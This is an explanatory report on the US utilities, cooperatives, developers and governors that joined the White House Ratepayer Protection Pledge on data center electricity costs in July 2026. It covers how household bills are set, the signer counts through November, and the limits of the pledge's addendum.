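# The US utilities that signed the White House pledge on AI electricity costs in July 2026

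## What is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and who sets a household's electricity bill?

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary White House document whose signers promise that data centers, the large computer facilities behind cloud services and artificial intelligence, will not raise other customers' electricity bills. Seven technology companies signed it in March 2026. On July 23, 2026, at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) headquarters in Washington, President Donald Trump announced that utilities, electric cooperatives, data center developers and governors had joined them. The White House counted 23 governors and at least 187 companies, according to *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026).

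The pledge is not a law, and it has no enforcement mechanism, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report. Data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, according to the same report, and a Department of Energy study projects a share between 9.5% and 15.3% in 2030. Meeting that demand will require new power plants and lines. Whether ratepayers, meaning anyone who pays an electricity bill, will pay for them depends on who sets the bill, which varies by state and supplier in the United States.

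### What a household pays for

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local distribution networks deliver it to homes. The table below shows the average share of cost for each, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents government-owned utilities, though the split varies by utility.

| Part of the bill | Average share of cost | Who sets the price |
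|---|---|---|
| Generation | 58% | State or local regulators where the utility owns its power plants; a wholesale market where plant owners compete |
| Transmission | 13% | For wholesale service, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission; utilities generally pass the charge straight on |
| Distribution | 29% | State or local regulators |

Households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. The association's shares would divide that into very roughly 10 cents for generation, 2 for transmission and 5 for distribution.

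States differ most in how they handle generation. In some, a single "vertically integrated" utility still owns everything from the power plant to the meter, and a state commission reviews what it builds and charges. Other states broke up that arrangement in the late twentieth century. Their utilities kept the wires but buy power from competing generators in markets run by regional grid operators. The largest operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, plus the District of Columbia.

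In such a market, auctions determine the generation cost in a household's bill. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Generators offer power at a price, the operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until they cover that hour's demand, and the last plant needed sets the price that every plant receives. When demand rises, the last plant needed is more expensive, which raises the price of all the power sold, including power for homes that used no more than before. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants for promising to be available at future peaks. Utilities have to buy enough capacity to cover their forecast peak plus a margin.

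### Suppliers, commissions and rate cases

Three kinds of utility sell electricity to American homes. An investor-owned utility, such as Duke Energy, belongs to shareholders, and a state utility commission approves its retail prices. A public power utility belongs to a city, a district, a state or the federal government, and its council or governing board usually sets its prices. An electric cooperative is a non-profit owned by its customers, who elect the board that usually sets its prices. When a cooperative signs the pledge, its promise to keep data center costs off its members' bills depends largely on its own board's decisions, whereas an investor-owned utility needs a state commission to agree.

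The commissions date from the early 1900s, when states gave each utility a monopoly in its territory and, in return, required it to serve everyone there at prices a regulator had approved. The regulator and the utility settle those prices in a rate case, a formal proceeding with two main steps.

The first step is to fix how much money the utility may collect in a year, its revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

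The rate base is the value of the plants, lines and other equipment the utility has invested in. Shareholders make their money from the last term, so an investor-owned utility earns more when it builds more with the commission's approval. That gives it a clear interest in attracting data centers.

The second step is to divide the total among groups of customers. Analysts sort each cost by whether it depends on how much energy customers use, how much capacity they need at busy hours, or how many customers there are. For example, each group's share of the cost of a power plant needed to meet the summer peak might depend on how much power the group uses in the hour when total demand is highest. These rules leave room for argument. According to the University of Florida, the utility proposes a division first, and then factories, retail chains and data centers, which can afford to hire experts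 in cost allocation, propose their own.

Rates typically change only every few years. A data center that opens between rate cases may therefore add costs or revenue that current prices do not reflect.

### How one data center can move everyone's bill

Cost shifting means charging other customers for a cost that one customer or group caused. In a hypothetical example, a small utility's plants and wires cost $100 million a year no matter how much they are used. The utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover these fixed costs. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,000 toward them. Then a data center arrives and buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year.

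- Suppose the utility has room to spare and builds nothing. The same $100 million now spreads over 1.25 billion kilowatt-hours, the charge drops to 8 cents, and the household pays $800.
- Suppose instead that the utility has to build a plant and lines costing another $50 million a year, and charges everyone the same rate. The charge becomes 12 cents and the household pays $1,200, although nothing about its own use has changed.
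- If the commission bills the data center for the whole $50 million, the household is back at $1,000. Any contribution the data center makes to the older costs on top of that brings the household's bill below $1,000.
- The worst case is a utility that builds for a data center that never opens. Existing customers then carry $150 million on their own, and the household pays $1,500.

The last of these cases is the reason the pledge includes a promise to pay for power "whether they use the electricity or not".

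Past evidence on how data centers affect electricity prices is fairly reassuring. Lawson and colleagues cite research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that prices generally fell from 2019 through 2025 in the states where data center demand grew most, possibly because fixed costs were spread over more sales. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, legislative analysts concluded in 2024 that rates at the time allocated costs appropriately, as E&E News reported in *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*. They also expected growing demand to raise system costs for all customers.

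Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 quantitative studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review, but Beer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies show only correlation and that the risk of cost shifting "is not absent". Researchers may well miss cost shifting if they cannot see the contracts between utilities and data centers. Fortune (2025) described a Harvard report which argued that utilities can offer favored customers special deals, shift the cost of the discounts to regular ratepayers, and often keep the rates confidential under state law.

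Data centers can also raise bills through the wholesale market, even if no utility misallocates a cost. PJM's benchmark capacity price rose 833% between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, and forecasts of data center demand contributed. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the rise to growing demand, most of it from data centers, and the rest to factors such as changes in market rules and plant retirements. All customers in a PJM zone pay the same capacity price. A state commission can influence how a utility divides its capacity bill among customer groups, but it does not set the price.

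How much such a jump affects a household's bill depends partly on whether its utility owns power plants. The magazine cites an analysis for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, which found that utilities without their own plants generally pass capacity costs directly to customers. Customers of Dominion Energy, which owns plants, saw only minor effects on their bills even though the capacity price in its zone rose 798%.

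### From the State of the Union to July 23

Trump announced the pledge in the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4. They agreed to supply or buy new power for their data centers, pay for the grid upgrades, pay for what is built for them even if they don't use it, hire locally, and help the grid in emergencies.

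Trump issued a proclamation the same day. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) has two operative sentences. In one, Trump declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States", and in the other he records that seven companies have accepted the terms. He did not instruct any agency to act or set a penalty. Power Magazine pointed out that week that the White House's account of the terms did not mention independent audits or a way to determine whether a company had covered its costs.

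In the proclamation, the companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. This is a much stronger commitment than agreeing to cover their own costs, because a company can pay for all the electricity and wires it uses and still push up the auction price for its neighbors. The commitment to bring new supply is meant to prevent that, but it works only if the new plants arrive about as fast as the data centers do, and Lawson and colleagues observe that power plants and lines typically take several years longer to build than data centers. Energy market experts doubted from the first day that the arrangement would protect households, as Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*.

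The next signers became known in July. The first governor to confirm signing was probably Greg Gianforte of Montana, whose office's July 8 press release, *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (2026), described him as one of several governors to sign. On July 13, Reuters's *White House to rally utilities, data centers for AI power cost pledge* cited three people familiar with a plan to bring in utilities, data center developers and governors at an event in the coming weeks. Two days later, *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* (Plautz, Colman and colleagues, 2026) reported that state officials had confirmed the governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri had signed, and that seven people said utilities were expected to follow. The White House would not name any signers until the announcement on July 23.

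### Why the March version was incomplete

The seven companies that signed the pledge in March buy electricity for data centers, but none of them sets what households pay. Under the third commitment of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), each company is to negotiate special rates for its data centers with the local utility and the state, but in March neither the utilities nor the states had promised anything. Amazon could offer to pay the full cost of a new substation, but the local utility would still have to propose a rate that charged Amazon for it, and a commission would have to approve that rate if the utility is investor-owned.

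Explaining the expansion, a White House official told Reuters in July that the pledge had been "so impactful that additional stakeholders also want to sign it". On the day of the announcement, spokeswoman Taylor Rogers said the aim was for everyone involved in building and powering data centers to cover their own costs (Bonilla Muñiz, 2026, *Indiana governor signs Trump data center ratepayer protection pledge*). Politics probably played a part too. Boak and Daly described data centers as a lightning rod ahead of the November midterm elections, with opposition in both parties.

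The White House's web page for the pledge, *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, acknowledges that skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, questioned whether anyone could enforce it, since state regulators, electricity buyers and electricity sellers set power prices. It responds that the pledge "now has commitments from every one of them", and from the developers as well. The EPA (2026) argued much the same in its announcement, describing the new signers as the "full chain of parties" whose decisions determine a family's monthly bill.

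The utilities' signatures answer part of the objection, because a technology company that wants to pay its own costs now has a counterpart that has promised to help. But the states' signers are governors, while rate cases are decided by commissions, and no commission is on the White House's list. PJM and the other regional grid operators are not on it either, although their auctions set much of the price of generation in the states they serve. The skeptics had also asked about enforcement, and adding more volunteers does not make the pledge enforceable.

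## How many utilities signed by late July 2026, and which ones?

The White House listed 55 utilities and about 106 electric cooperatives as signers on July 23, 2026. Cooperatives are also utilities, so about 161 of the new signers came from the electricity supply side. The number of separate companies is lower because some signers are subsidiaries of other signers and a few are trade associations. The "200" in the headlines is the total for all new signers, including data center developers and 23 governors.

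### The July counts

The White House's July 23 announcement, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, gave the total as "more than 200 additional utilities, data center developers, cooperatives, and states". An Associated Press story by Boak and Daly, NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*, and an article in MeriTalk, which covers government technology, gave more detail.

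| Source | Utilities | Cooperatives | Developers | Governors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boak and Daly | 55 | Not given | 27 | 23 | At least 210 |
| NOTUS | 55 | 106 | 28 | 23 | 212 |
| MeriTalk | Over 150, including cooperatives | Included at left | 29 | 23 | Over 202 |
| White House | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown | More than 200 |

Boak and Daly's count closely matches NOTUS's. They report at least 187 companies plus the governors. Subtracting 55 utilities and 27 developers from 187 leaves 105, one fewer than NOTUS's count of cooperatives. The 187 appears to exclude the seven technology companies that signed in March, since including them would leave only 98 cooperatives. Adding those seven to NOTUS's figures gives a total of 219 signers.

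The reported number of developers ranges from 27 to 29, and none of the reports explains why. The White House may have been adding names to its web page while reporters were counting. A Daily Caller News Foundation story, which the California consumer group TURN reposted, cited that page for 55 utilities, 27 data center companies and 23 governors, so the Associated Press figures probably matched the page at the time.

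The totals pass 200 only if they include governors. Without them, there are between 187 and 189 new signers. Several accounts missed this distinction. Moon (2026), in *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*, described the whole total as companies. Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’* (2026) described all 187 as utility companies and data center developers, which is accurate only if utilities include cooperatives. An Oklahoma cooperative announced that it was among the first 188 utilities to sign, according to KSCB News' *Tri-County Electric Cooperative Among First Utilities in Nation to Sign Ratepayer Protection* (2026). Since 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives and 27 developers add up to 188, the cooperative seems to have counted the developers as utilities.

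Other sources differ on who belongs in the total. The Missouri Times' *New White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge Mirrors Missouri's Landmark SB 4* (2026), a press release from July 29, included the large technology companies in its total of "more than 200". The EPA listed "state legislators" among the new signers, but no published count includes any.

### Which utilities signed in July

The White House's signed copy of the expanded pledge lists the 23 governors below the addendum but no utilities. The White House names the companies only on a web page, and that list has since grown. The most reliable evidence of who signed in July is therefore what reporters and the utilities published that week.

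Boak and Daly named five of the country's largest investor-owned utilities as signers: NextEra Energy, Duke Energy, American Electric Power (AEP), Southern Company and Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E). NOTUS added Avangrid, Dominion and Entergy. PPL Corporation (2026) announced on July 23 that it had signed. The White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* collects statements from other signers, including OGE Energy, the parent of Oklahoma Gas & Electric, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation.

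| Signer | Ownership | Main service area | July evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextEra Energy | Investor-owned | Florida | Boak and Daly; NOTUS |
| Duke Energy | Investor-owned | The Carolinas, Florida, Indiana, Ohio, Kentucky | Boak and Daly |
| Southern Company | Investor-owned | Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi | Boak and Daly |
| Dominion Energy | Investor-owned | Virginia, the Carolinas | NOTUS |
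| Entergy | Investor-owned | Louisiana, Arkansas, Mississippi, Texas | NOTUS |
| AEP | Investor-owned | Eleven states, from Michigan and Virginia to Texas | Boak and Daly; White House |
| OGE Energy | Investor-owned | Oklahoma, western Arkansas | White House |
| PPL | Investor-owned | Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Rhode Island | PPL Corporation |
| Avangrid | Investor-owned | New York, Connecticut, Maine | NOTUS |
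| PG&E | Investor-owned | Northern and central California | Boak and Daly; NOTUS |
| TVA | Federal | Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states | White House |

The South is the best represented region, but the signers also include utilities in states whose governors did not sign, such as California, Pennsylvania and New York.

Several subsidiaries signed in their own names. AEP told the White House that its "operating companies", the local utilities it owns, had signed. Two of them, Kentucky Power (2026) and Indiana Michigan Power, published their own announcements the same day. Yaffee (2026) reported in *Alabama Power signs on to President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* that Alabama Power, a Southern Company subsidiary, had signed.

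The American Public Power Association published a list of the public power signers on July 24. It has 17 names in addition to the association itself, and 13 of them are utilities or agencies that supply power:

- In the Southeast, TVA, Santee Cooper in South Carolina, the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia and the Florida Municipal Power Agency.
- In the middle of the country, the Nebraska and Omaha public power districts, the Grand River Dam Authority in Oklahoma, the Lower Colorado River Authority in Texas and Conway Corp in Arkansas.
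- In the West, Salt River Project in Arizona, Colorado Springs Utilities, the Snohomish County Public Utility District in Washington and Northern Wasco County PUD in Oregon.

The other four are membership groups: ElectriCities of North Carolina, the Public Power Council, the Tennessee Valley Public Power Association and the Large Public Power Council.

The White House's later list puts two of the membership groups, the Public Power Council and the Tennessee Valley association, under cooperatives. If the White House sorted them the same way in July, 16 of the 55 utilities were public power bodies or their associations. The remaining 39 or so would be investor-owned companies and their subsidiaries.

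Fewer of the July cooperatives are known by name. Robert Pierce of the Leader & Times, a Kansas newspaper, identified nine in Oklahoma: Tri-County, Cimarron, CKEnergy, Cookson Hills, East Central, Indian, Kiamichi, Northwestern and Southeastern. They are 30% of the 30 cooperatives that deliver power to homes in the state, well above the national rate. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) represents nearly 900 cooperatives, so 106 signers would be about 12% of them even if all were individual cooperatives.

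Not every utility that expressed support signed the pledge. *Dairyland Supports Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reported that the chief executive of Dairyland Power, a Wisconsin-based power supplier, had attended the July 23 event, but Dairyland was still not on the White House's list in November. Cooper (2026), in *PSO supports Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, also reported support from Public Service Company of Oklahoma. That utility is on the November list and belongs to AEP, whose operating companies had signed. In the White House's collection of statements, National Grid's president praised customer protection but did not mention signing.

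### The list in November

A November 23, 2026 copy of the White House's web page has 327 entries, not counting governors. The table compares that count with NOTUS's figures for July.

| White House label | July 23 | November 23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 55 | 72 | +17 |
| Cooperative | 106 | 207 | +101 |
| Data center | 28 | 48, including the seven March signers | +13, leaving those seven out |
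| Total | 189 | 327 | +131, leaving those seven out |

Cooperatives account for 101 of the 131 additions, so most of the growth since July came from small suppliers. The page's text refers to "more than 300 organizations" in four groups, including the governors.

The 72 utilities now on the list include most of the country's large investor-owned companies. The July reports did not name several of these, including Exelon, whose utilities serve Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington; Xcel Energy in Minnesota and Colorado; FirstEnergy in Ohio and Pennsylvania; Berkshire Hathaway Energy in Iowa and the West; and Southern California Edison. Michigan's two big utilities, DTE Energy and Consumers Energy, are also on the list. Many of these companies probably signed in July. The list had 55 utilities then, so most of the current 72 must have been on it unless many signers left and were replaced.

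At least one of the public power signers from July, ElectriCities of North Carolina, is missing from the November list. It may have withdrawn, or the White House may have left it off by mistake.

The cooperatives are concentrated in the South, the Midwest and the Great Plains. Mississippi has about 20 entries and Georgia nearly as many, while Eastern Maine Electric is the only cooperative from New England. Some, such as Basin Electric in North Dakota, Tri-State in Colorado and Oglethorpe Power in Georgia, are very large wholesale suppliers that sell electricity to local cooperatives rather than to homes.

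The labels are not fully reliable. Three Nebraska public power districts, Butler, McCook and Norris, are labeled cooperatives but are public bodies. "Central Electric Cooperative" and "Central Electric Cooperative, Inc." have the same web address, so they may be a single organization. Two Tri-County cooperatives, one listed in Texas, also share an address, but one of the links may be wrong. These errors change the totals by only a few entries.

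Some of the 72 utilities have no household customers. ITC Holdings, for example, owns transmission lines and does not sell electricity to homes. National Grid appears only as National Grid Ventures, which is separate from the company's regulated utilities that deliver power in New York and Massachusetts. If the entry covers only National Grid Ventures, those regulated utilities have not signed.

### Parents, subsidiaries and associations

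AEP has eight of the 72 utility entries: the parent company, AEP Ohio, AEP Texas, Appalachian Power, Indiana Michigan Power, Kentucky Power, Public Service Company of Oklahoma and Southwestern Electric Power. Three other groups also appear more than once.

| Group | Entries in November | Entries beyond the first |
|---|---|---|
| AEP | 8 | 7 |
| ALLETE, with Minnesota Power and Superior Water, Light & Power | 3 | 2 |
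| UNS Energy, with Tucson Electric Power and UniSource Energy Services | 3 | 2 |
| Southern Company, with one joint entry for Georgia Power, Mississippi Power and Alabama Power | 2 | 1 |

Removing these 12 repeats leaves 60 entries. Two of those are trade associations, the American Public Power Association and the Large Public Power Council, so the list has about 58 separate utilities or utility groups, 45 of them investor-owned and 13 public. Sempra and Oncor are listed separately but could be counted as one, since Sempra owns about 80% of Oncor.

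The July count probably also included repeats. AEP and its subsidiaries Kentucky Power and Indiana Michigan Power all announced signatures or appeared in reports that week. If the White House gave AEP eight entries from the start, the company made up about a seventh of the 55.

A subsidiary's signature still has some value. Kentucky Power, unlike its parent AEP, sells power to households and has to defend its prices before Kentucky's commission, so its promise is easier to compare with a particular rate case. The White House also listed companies inconsistently. Duke, Exelon, Entergy and FirstEnergy each own several local utilities but have one entry apiece. The total would have been much higher if the White House had listed every company the way it listed AEP, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how much of the industry signed.

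The 207 cooperative entries include eight associations. NRECA is national, five others represent cooperatives in Louisiana, Minnesota, Mississippi, North Dakota and Oklahoma, and the last two are the Public Power Council, in the Pacific Northwest, and the Tennessee Valley association. Excluding the associations and the three Nebraska districts leaves about 196 cooperatives, a little over a fifth of NRECA's nearly 900.

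Even among these, several entries can serve the same household. A member of Jackson EMC, a cooperative northeast of Atlanta, gets much of its electricity from Oglethorpe Power over lines that belong to Georgia Transmission, and Georgia System Operations runs the control center. All four are on the list, but they share customers. Each signature still matters because each organization makes different decisions that affect the household's bill.

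### Does an association's signature bind its members?

The American Public Power Association said that it had signed "on behalf of public power", but its signature almost certainly does not commit all of the country's roughly 2,000 public power utilities. The association then listed the utilities and groups that were signing, which would have been pointless if its own signature already covered everyone. It also cannot set its members' prices, since that is usually up to each member's own council or board.

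NRECA agrees with the pledge's central idea, that data centers should cover all of their costs, but it leaves the decisions to the nearly 900 separate boards of its member cooperatives. In *Matheson Applauds President Trump’s Focus on Keeping Electricity Reliable and Affordable*, NRECA says each cooperative "must retain the autonomy" to decide whether serving a data center is in its consumers' interest. It also says cooperatives need the flexibility to design their own agreements and rates.

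The Minnesota Rural Electric Association itself joined the pledge, according to the text of its *Minnesota Cooperatives Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), although the title suggests that the state's cooperatives had signed together. By November several Minnesota cooperatives, including Lake Country Power and Minnesota Valley Electric, had their own entries, which they would not have needed if the association had signed for them.

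The Large Public Power Council is a single entry on the list of signatories, but it says it has 29 member utilities with more than 35 million customers between them. Some members, such as Salt River Project and Santee Cooper, also signed separately. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, the country's largest municipal utility, belongs to the council but has no entry of its own, so a customer checking the list would conclude that it had not made the pledge.

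Under the addendum, new signers promise to apply the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". An association can do this through lobbying, advice and model contracts. TVA, by contrast, approves the retail prices of the local power companies that buy its electricity, so its signature could affect customers of companies that did not sign.

The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the association of investor-owned utilities, supported the pledge but is not on the November list, so investor-owned companies appear there only through their own signatures or those of their parent companies. *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers* (EEI, 2026) recorded the association's support for the pledge in March, and EEI's chief executive was the first person quoted in the White House's collection of statements.

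### Who is missing

The largest missing utilities are in the Northeast. The November list does not include Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City and most of Westchester County, or Eversource, which serves much of Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire. National Grid is on the list only through its Ventures business, so the main electric utilities of New York City, Boston and Buffalo have not signed. Smaller investor-owned utilities are missing elsewhere, including Duquesne Light in Pittsburgh and Public Service Company of New Mexico.

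Neither Consolidated Edison nor Eversource appears to have given a public reason for not signing. Most of the states they serve have Democratic governors, but utilities in such states were clearly free to join, since PG&E, Avangrid and PPL all signed in July despite operating largely in them. The governors who signed are all Republicans, and the Democratic governors of Maryland and Pennsylvania told NOTUS through spokespeople that they had not been invited. Consolidated Edison may have had less to promise. Few very large data centers are likely to be built in New York City, and Governor Kathy Hochul had ordered a one-year statewide ban on building large ones, as Boak and Daly reported.

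Several big public power utilities are also missing, including those that serve Los Angeles, San Antonio, Austin, Sacramento, Seattle and Jacksonville. The San Antonio and Austin utilities matter more than most because Texas is one of the busiest states for data center construction, and its governor did sign.

### Does the pledge cover 80% of US electricity and 263 million people?

On July 23 the White House said the pledge covered 80% of the electricity delivered to the country's homes and businesses, and would protect the bills of 263 million people if a data center opened near them. The EPA repeated the 80% figure in its own release. Neither these announcements nor the pledge's web page explains how the figures were calculated.

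Utilities report their sales and customer numbers to the U.S. Energy Information Administration every year on Form EIA-861. Anyone with a dated list of signers could use these reports to calculate the signers' share of national electricity sales. The White House has published neither a table of signers' sales nor the list of utilities it counted.

The industry's own figures provide a rougher check on the 263 million. EEI's members serve nearly 250 million people and NRECA's cooperatives serve 42 million, which leaves about 50 million of the country's roughly 340 million people for public power.

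Consolidated Edison and Eversource together supply very roughly 17 million people. If every investor-owned utility except these two had signed, those signers would serve about 233 million. TVA's region adds 10 million, for a total of 243 million. The remaining public power and cooperative signers would have to serve the other 20 million, about a quarter of the people such suppliers serve outside TVA's region.

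That is plausible, but only if the count is generous. It has to treat a parent company's signature as covering all of its local utilities, and probably a wholesale supplier's signature as covering every household that its member cooperatives serve. Only about 12% of cooperatives had signed in July, so counting only the customers of direct signers might well fall short.

The White House apparently did not count everyone whom an association represents. By the same arithmetic, if the American Public Power Association's signature covered all public power customers and NRECA's covered all cooperative members, the total would be about 325 million people, or 95% of the country. The White House's figure is far below that.

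In November, after 131 more organizations had joined, the White House web page still gave the coverage figures as 80% and 263 million people. One possible reason is that some of the newcomers serve people the White House had already counted through a wholesale supplier. It seems more likely that the White House updated the number of organizations but not the coverage figures, in which case the true share was somewhat higher in November than in July.

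The 80% also depends on what "delivered" means. In much of Texas and the Northeast, one company owns the local wires and another sells the electricity, so counting all the power that crosses a signer's wires gives a larger share than counting only the power the signer sells. In Houston, CenterPoint Energy, which is on the November list, delivers electricity to households that buy it from competing retailers such as Reliant or TXU Energy, neither of which is on the list.

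## What did a utility promise by signing?

A utility that signed in July most likely promised to apply the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible" in its position. That wording comes from the addendum, a paragraph the White House added to the pledge that month. The pledge's five commitments are promises by the companies that need data centers, so each utility has to work out what they mean for an electricity supplier. Most of the signers that explained their decision said the pledge matched what they were already doing.

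### The five commitments from a utility's side

In the first commitment, technology companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation to meet their new demand, and to pay its full cost. The power must come from plants that are new or "otherwise additive", which presumably means that they add to the supply that would have existed anyway. A utility can help by building a plant and charging the data center for it, or by letting the data center choose and pay for its own supply. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy to New Federal Data* (2026) calls for a formal program for the second option. Duke claims it already gives large companies this option, but outsiders cannot check because its contracts are confidential.

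A utility cannot make a technology company bring a power plant, and many utilities that own only wires cannot build one themselves. It can also be unclear which customers a plant is for. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* describes a dispute in Louisiana, where Entergy wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. A consultant to the state commission concluded that the plant would mainly serve Meta's data center complex and would raise other customers' rates. Entergy and Meta say the plant is for general growth in demand. If the consultant is right, Meta should pay for the plant under the pledge. However, buying an old plant adds to total supply only if the plant would otherwise have closed.

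The second commitment, on electricity delivery, is that companies will pay for all the upgrades their data centers require, "including adequate network upgrade costs". The cost of a substation that serves one data center is easy to assign. But upgrades deeper in the network serve many customers, and the word "adequate" does not specify the data center's share. Utilities have a good deal of control over this because their engineers study each new connection and they can ask for money before they build.

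In Arizona, for example, six electric cooperatives applied together for a streamlined process to keep existing customers from paying for new transmission and other infrastructure built for large customers. The Arizona Corporation Commission approved it unanimously on August 12, according to its *ACC Approves Measure to Ensure Electric Cooperative Customers Don't Pay for Large* (2026). Only one of the six, Mohave Electric, is on the White House's list of signers, so the other five seem to have sought the same protection without signing the pledge. Federally approved rules divide the cost of many regional transmission lines among utilities, which limits what a local process like this can do. A utility cannot exempt its own households from its share of that cost, though it may be able to ask its regulator to assign more of the share to data centers.

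Only the third commitment mentions utilities by name. Under it, technology companies "will voluntarily negotiate new, separate rate structures" with utilities and state governments, then pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. At a minimum, a utility that signs should be willing to negotiate. It can propose a large-load tariff, which sets published prices and terms only for very large users, with a minimum charge for the capacity a data center reserves. An investor-owned utility would also need its state commission to approve the tariff. The technology companies agreed only to negotiate, not to accept whatever a utility proposes.

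The fourth commitment, on local hiring and training, has little to do with utilities or electricity bills. A utility can hire local crews for its own construction and help pay for training, but it does not choose a data center's staff. Utilities still often cite the jobs. The Edison Electric Institute's *Electric Companies Unlock Rate Freezes* (2026) credits Duke with helping to create 2,000 temporary and 500 permanent jobs in one North Carolina county through its work with Amazon's cloud business.

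Finally, companies agree to coordinate with grid operators and to make their backup generators available "whenever possible" when power is scarce. In much of the Southeast the utility is the grid operator, so companies there would coordinate with utilities such as Duke and Southern. These utilities can offer data centers a contract that lets the utility cut their supply in an emergency, or pay them to use less power at busy hours. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that the pledge could encourage such contracts. A utility needs a company's agreement to start that company's generators, and air-quality permits often limit how many hours diesel units may run.

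### What the addendum leaves open

The addendum is a single sentence in which the signers "pledge to implement the principles established in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge" as far as their positions allow. Its stated purpose is to protect consumers from "price hikes" due to data centers and to lower electricity costs in the long term, while developing the infrastructure the country needs.

The word "principles" does not appear in the March text. A utility could take the word to mean all five commitments, or only the general idea that data centers should pay their own way. North Carolina's Department of Justice took the broader view on the day Duke signed, quoting the commitments on supply, delivery and separate rates as things Duke itself had promised to pursue.

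Read strictly, "to the greatest extent possible" would require a utility without a large-load tariff to draft one and file it with its commission, since it could do so. But the White House has not named anyone to judge what is possible. A utility that did less could say, sometimes truthfully, that its commission refused, that the data center threatened to go to another state, or that the cost came from a regional market.

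The addendum also lacks the terms that would let a customer check whether a utility had kept its word:

- It contains no rate or formula for what a data center should pay.
- There is no deadline. A utility could wait for its next rate case, and the lower costs are due only "in the long term".
- Signers do not have to report anything, including their contracts with data centers or the effect on household bills.
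- There is no penalty for breaking the promise.

The addendum also does not define a price rise, which may be the biggest gap. Suppose a household's monthly bill goes from $150 to $165 after a data center opens nearby. If storm repairs and fuel costs would have pushed the bill to $170 without the data center, the data center has saved the household $5. If they would have pushed it only to $160, the data center has cost the household $5. The household cannot tell from its bill which happened. Someone has to estimate what the bill would have been without the data center, and the utility usually has the best data to do this. Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that it is hard to separate the costs of serving data centers from the costs of serving other customers.

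At the July 23 event, Trump went further than the addendum, saying that bills for American families "will actually come down" (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). A utility could keep the promise in the addendum even if its customers' bills rose every year for other reasons.

The addendum's last part, on developing infrastructure, suits investor-owned utilities because they earn a return on what they build. It can also conflict with the rest of the promise if a utility builds for data centers that never open. Demand forecasts are very uncertain. TVA (2026) reports that its region will need between 11 and 32 gigawatts of additional capacity by 2040. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, has asked Duke for realistic projections of data center growth for this reason.

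### Did utilities sign the same text as the governors?

The public record does not show whether utilities signed the addendum or some other text. The White House's signed copy has only the 23 governors' names below the addendum. The White House web page lists utilities as "backing the pledge" and sets out "five commitments companies make when they sign", but it includes neither the addendum nor a separate text for utilities. AEP, OG&E and TVA mentioned signing the pledge in their statements to the White House, but none of them quoted the addendum.

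The utilities probably signed the same text as the governors. It contains the phrase "our respective positions", which fits a mixed group of utilities, developers and states better than a group of governors, who all hold the same position. However, the five commitments would be strange for a utility to adopt unchanged, since it would have to negotiate a rate with itself. Governor Greg Gianforte of Montana had signed by July 8, two weeks before the event, so the White House was evidently collecting at least some signatures separately, and utilities could have signed their own copies of the same page. If they signed a different letter instead, it could be stronger or weaker than the addendum.

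### Did the technology companies' obligations pass to utilities?

The EPA's July 23 announcement described the expansion in much stronger terms than the addendum did. The EPA summarized the technology companies' promise to supply their own power and pay its full cost "no matter what", then wrote that the pledge "extends those obligations" to utilities, developers and states.

The obligation to pay cannot literally apply to a utility. Amazon can pay for a power plant out of its own profits, whereas a utility normally recovers the cost of a plant from its customers. If utilities had taken on the obligation, their shareholders would have to bear the cost of serving data centers, and no signer has suggested that. A utility can try to charge that cost to the data centers rather than to its other customers.

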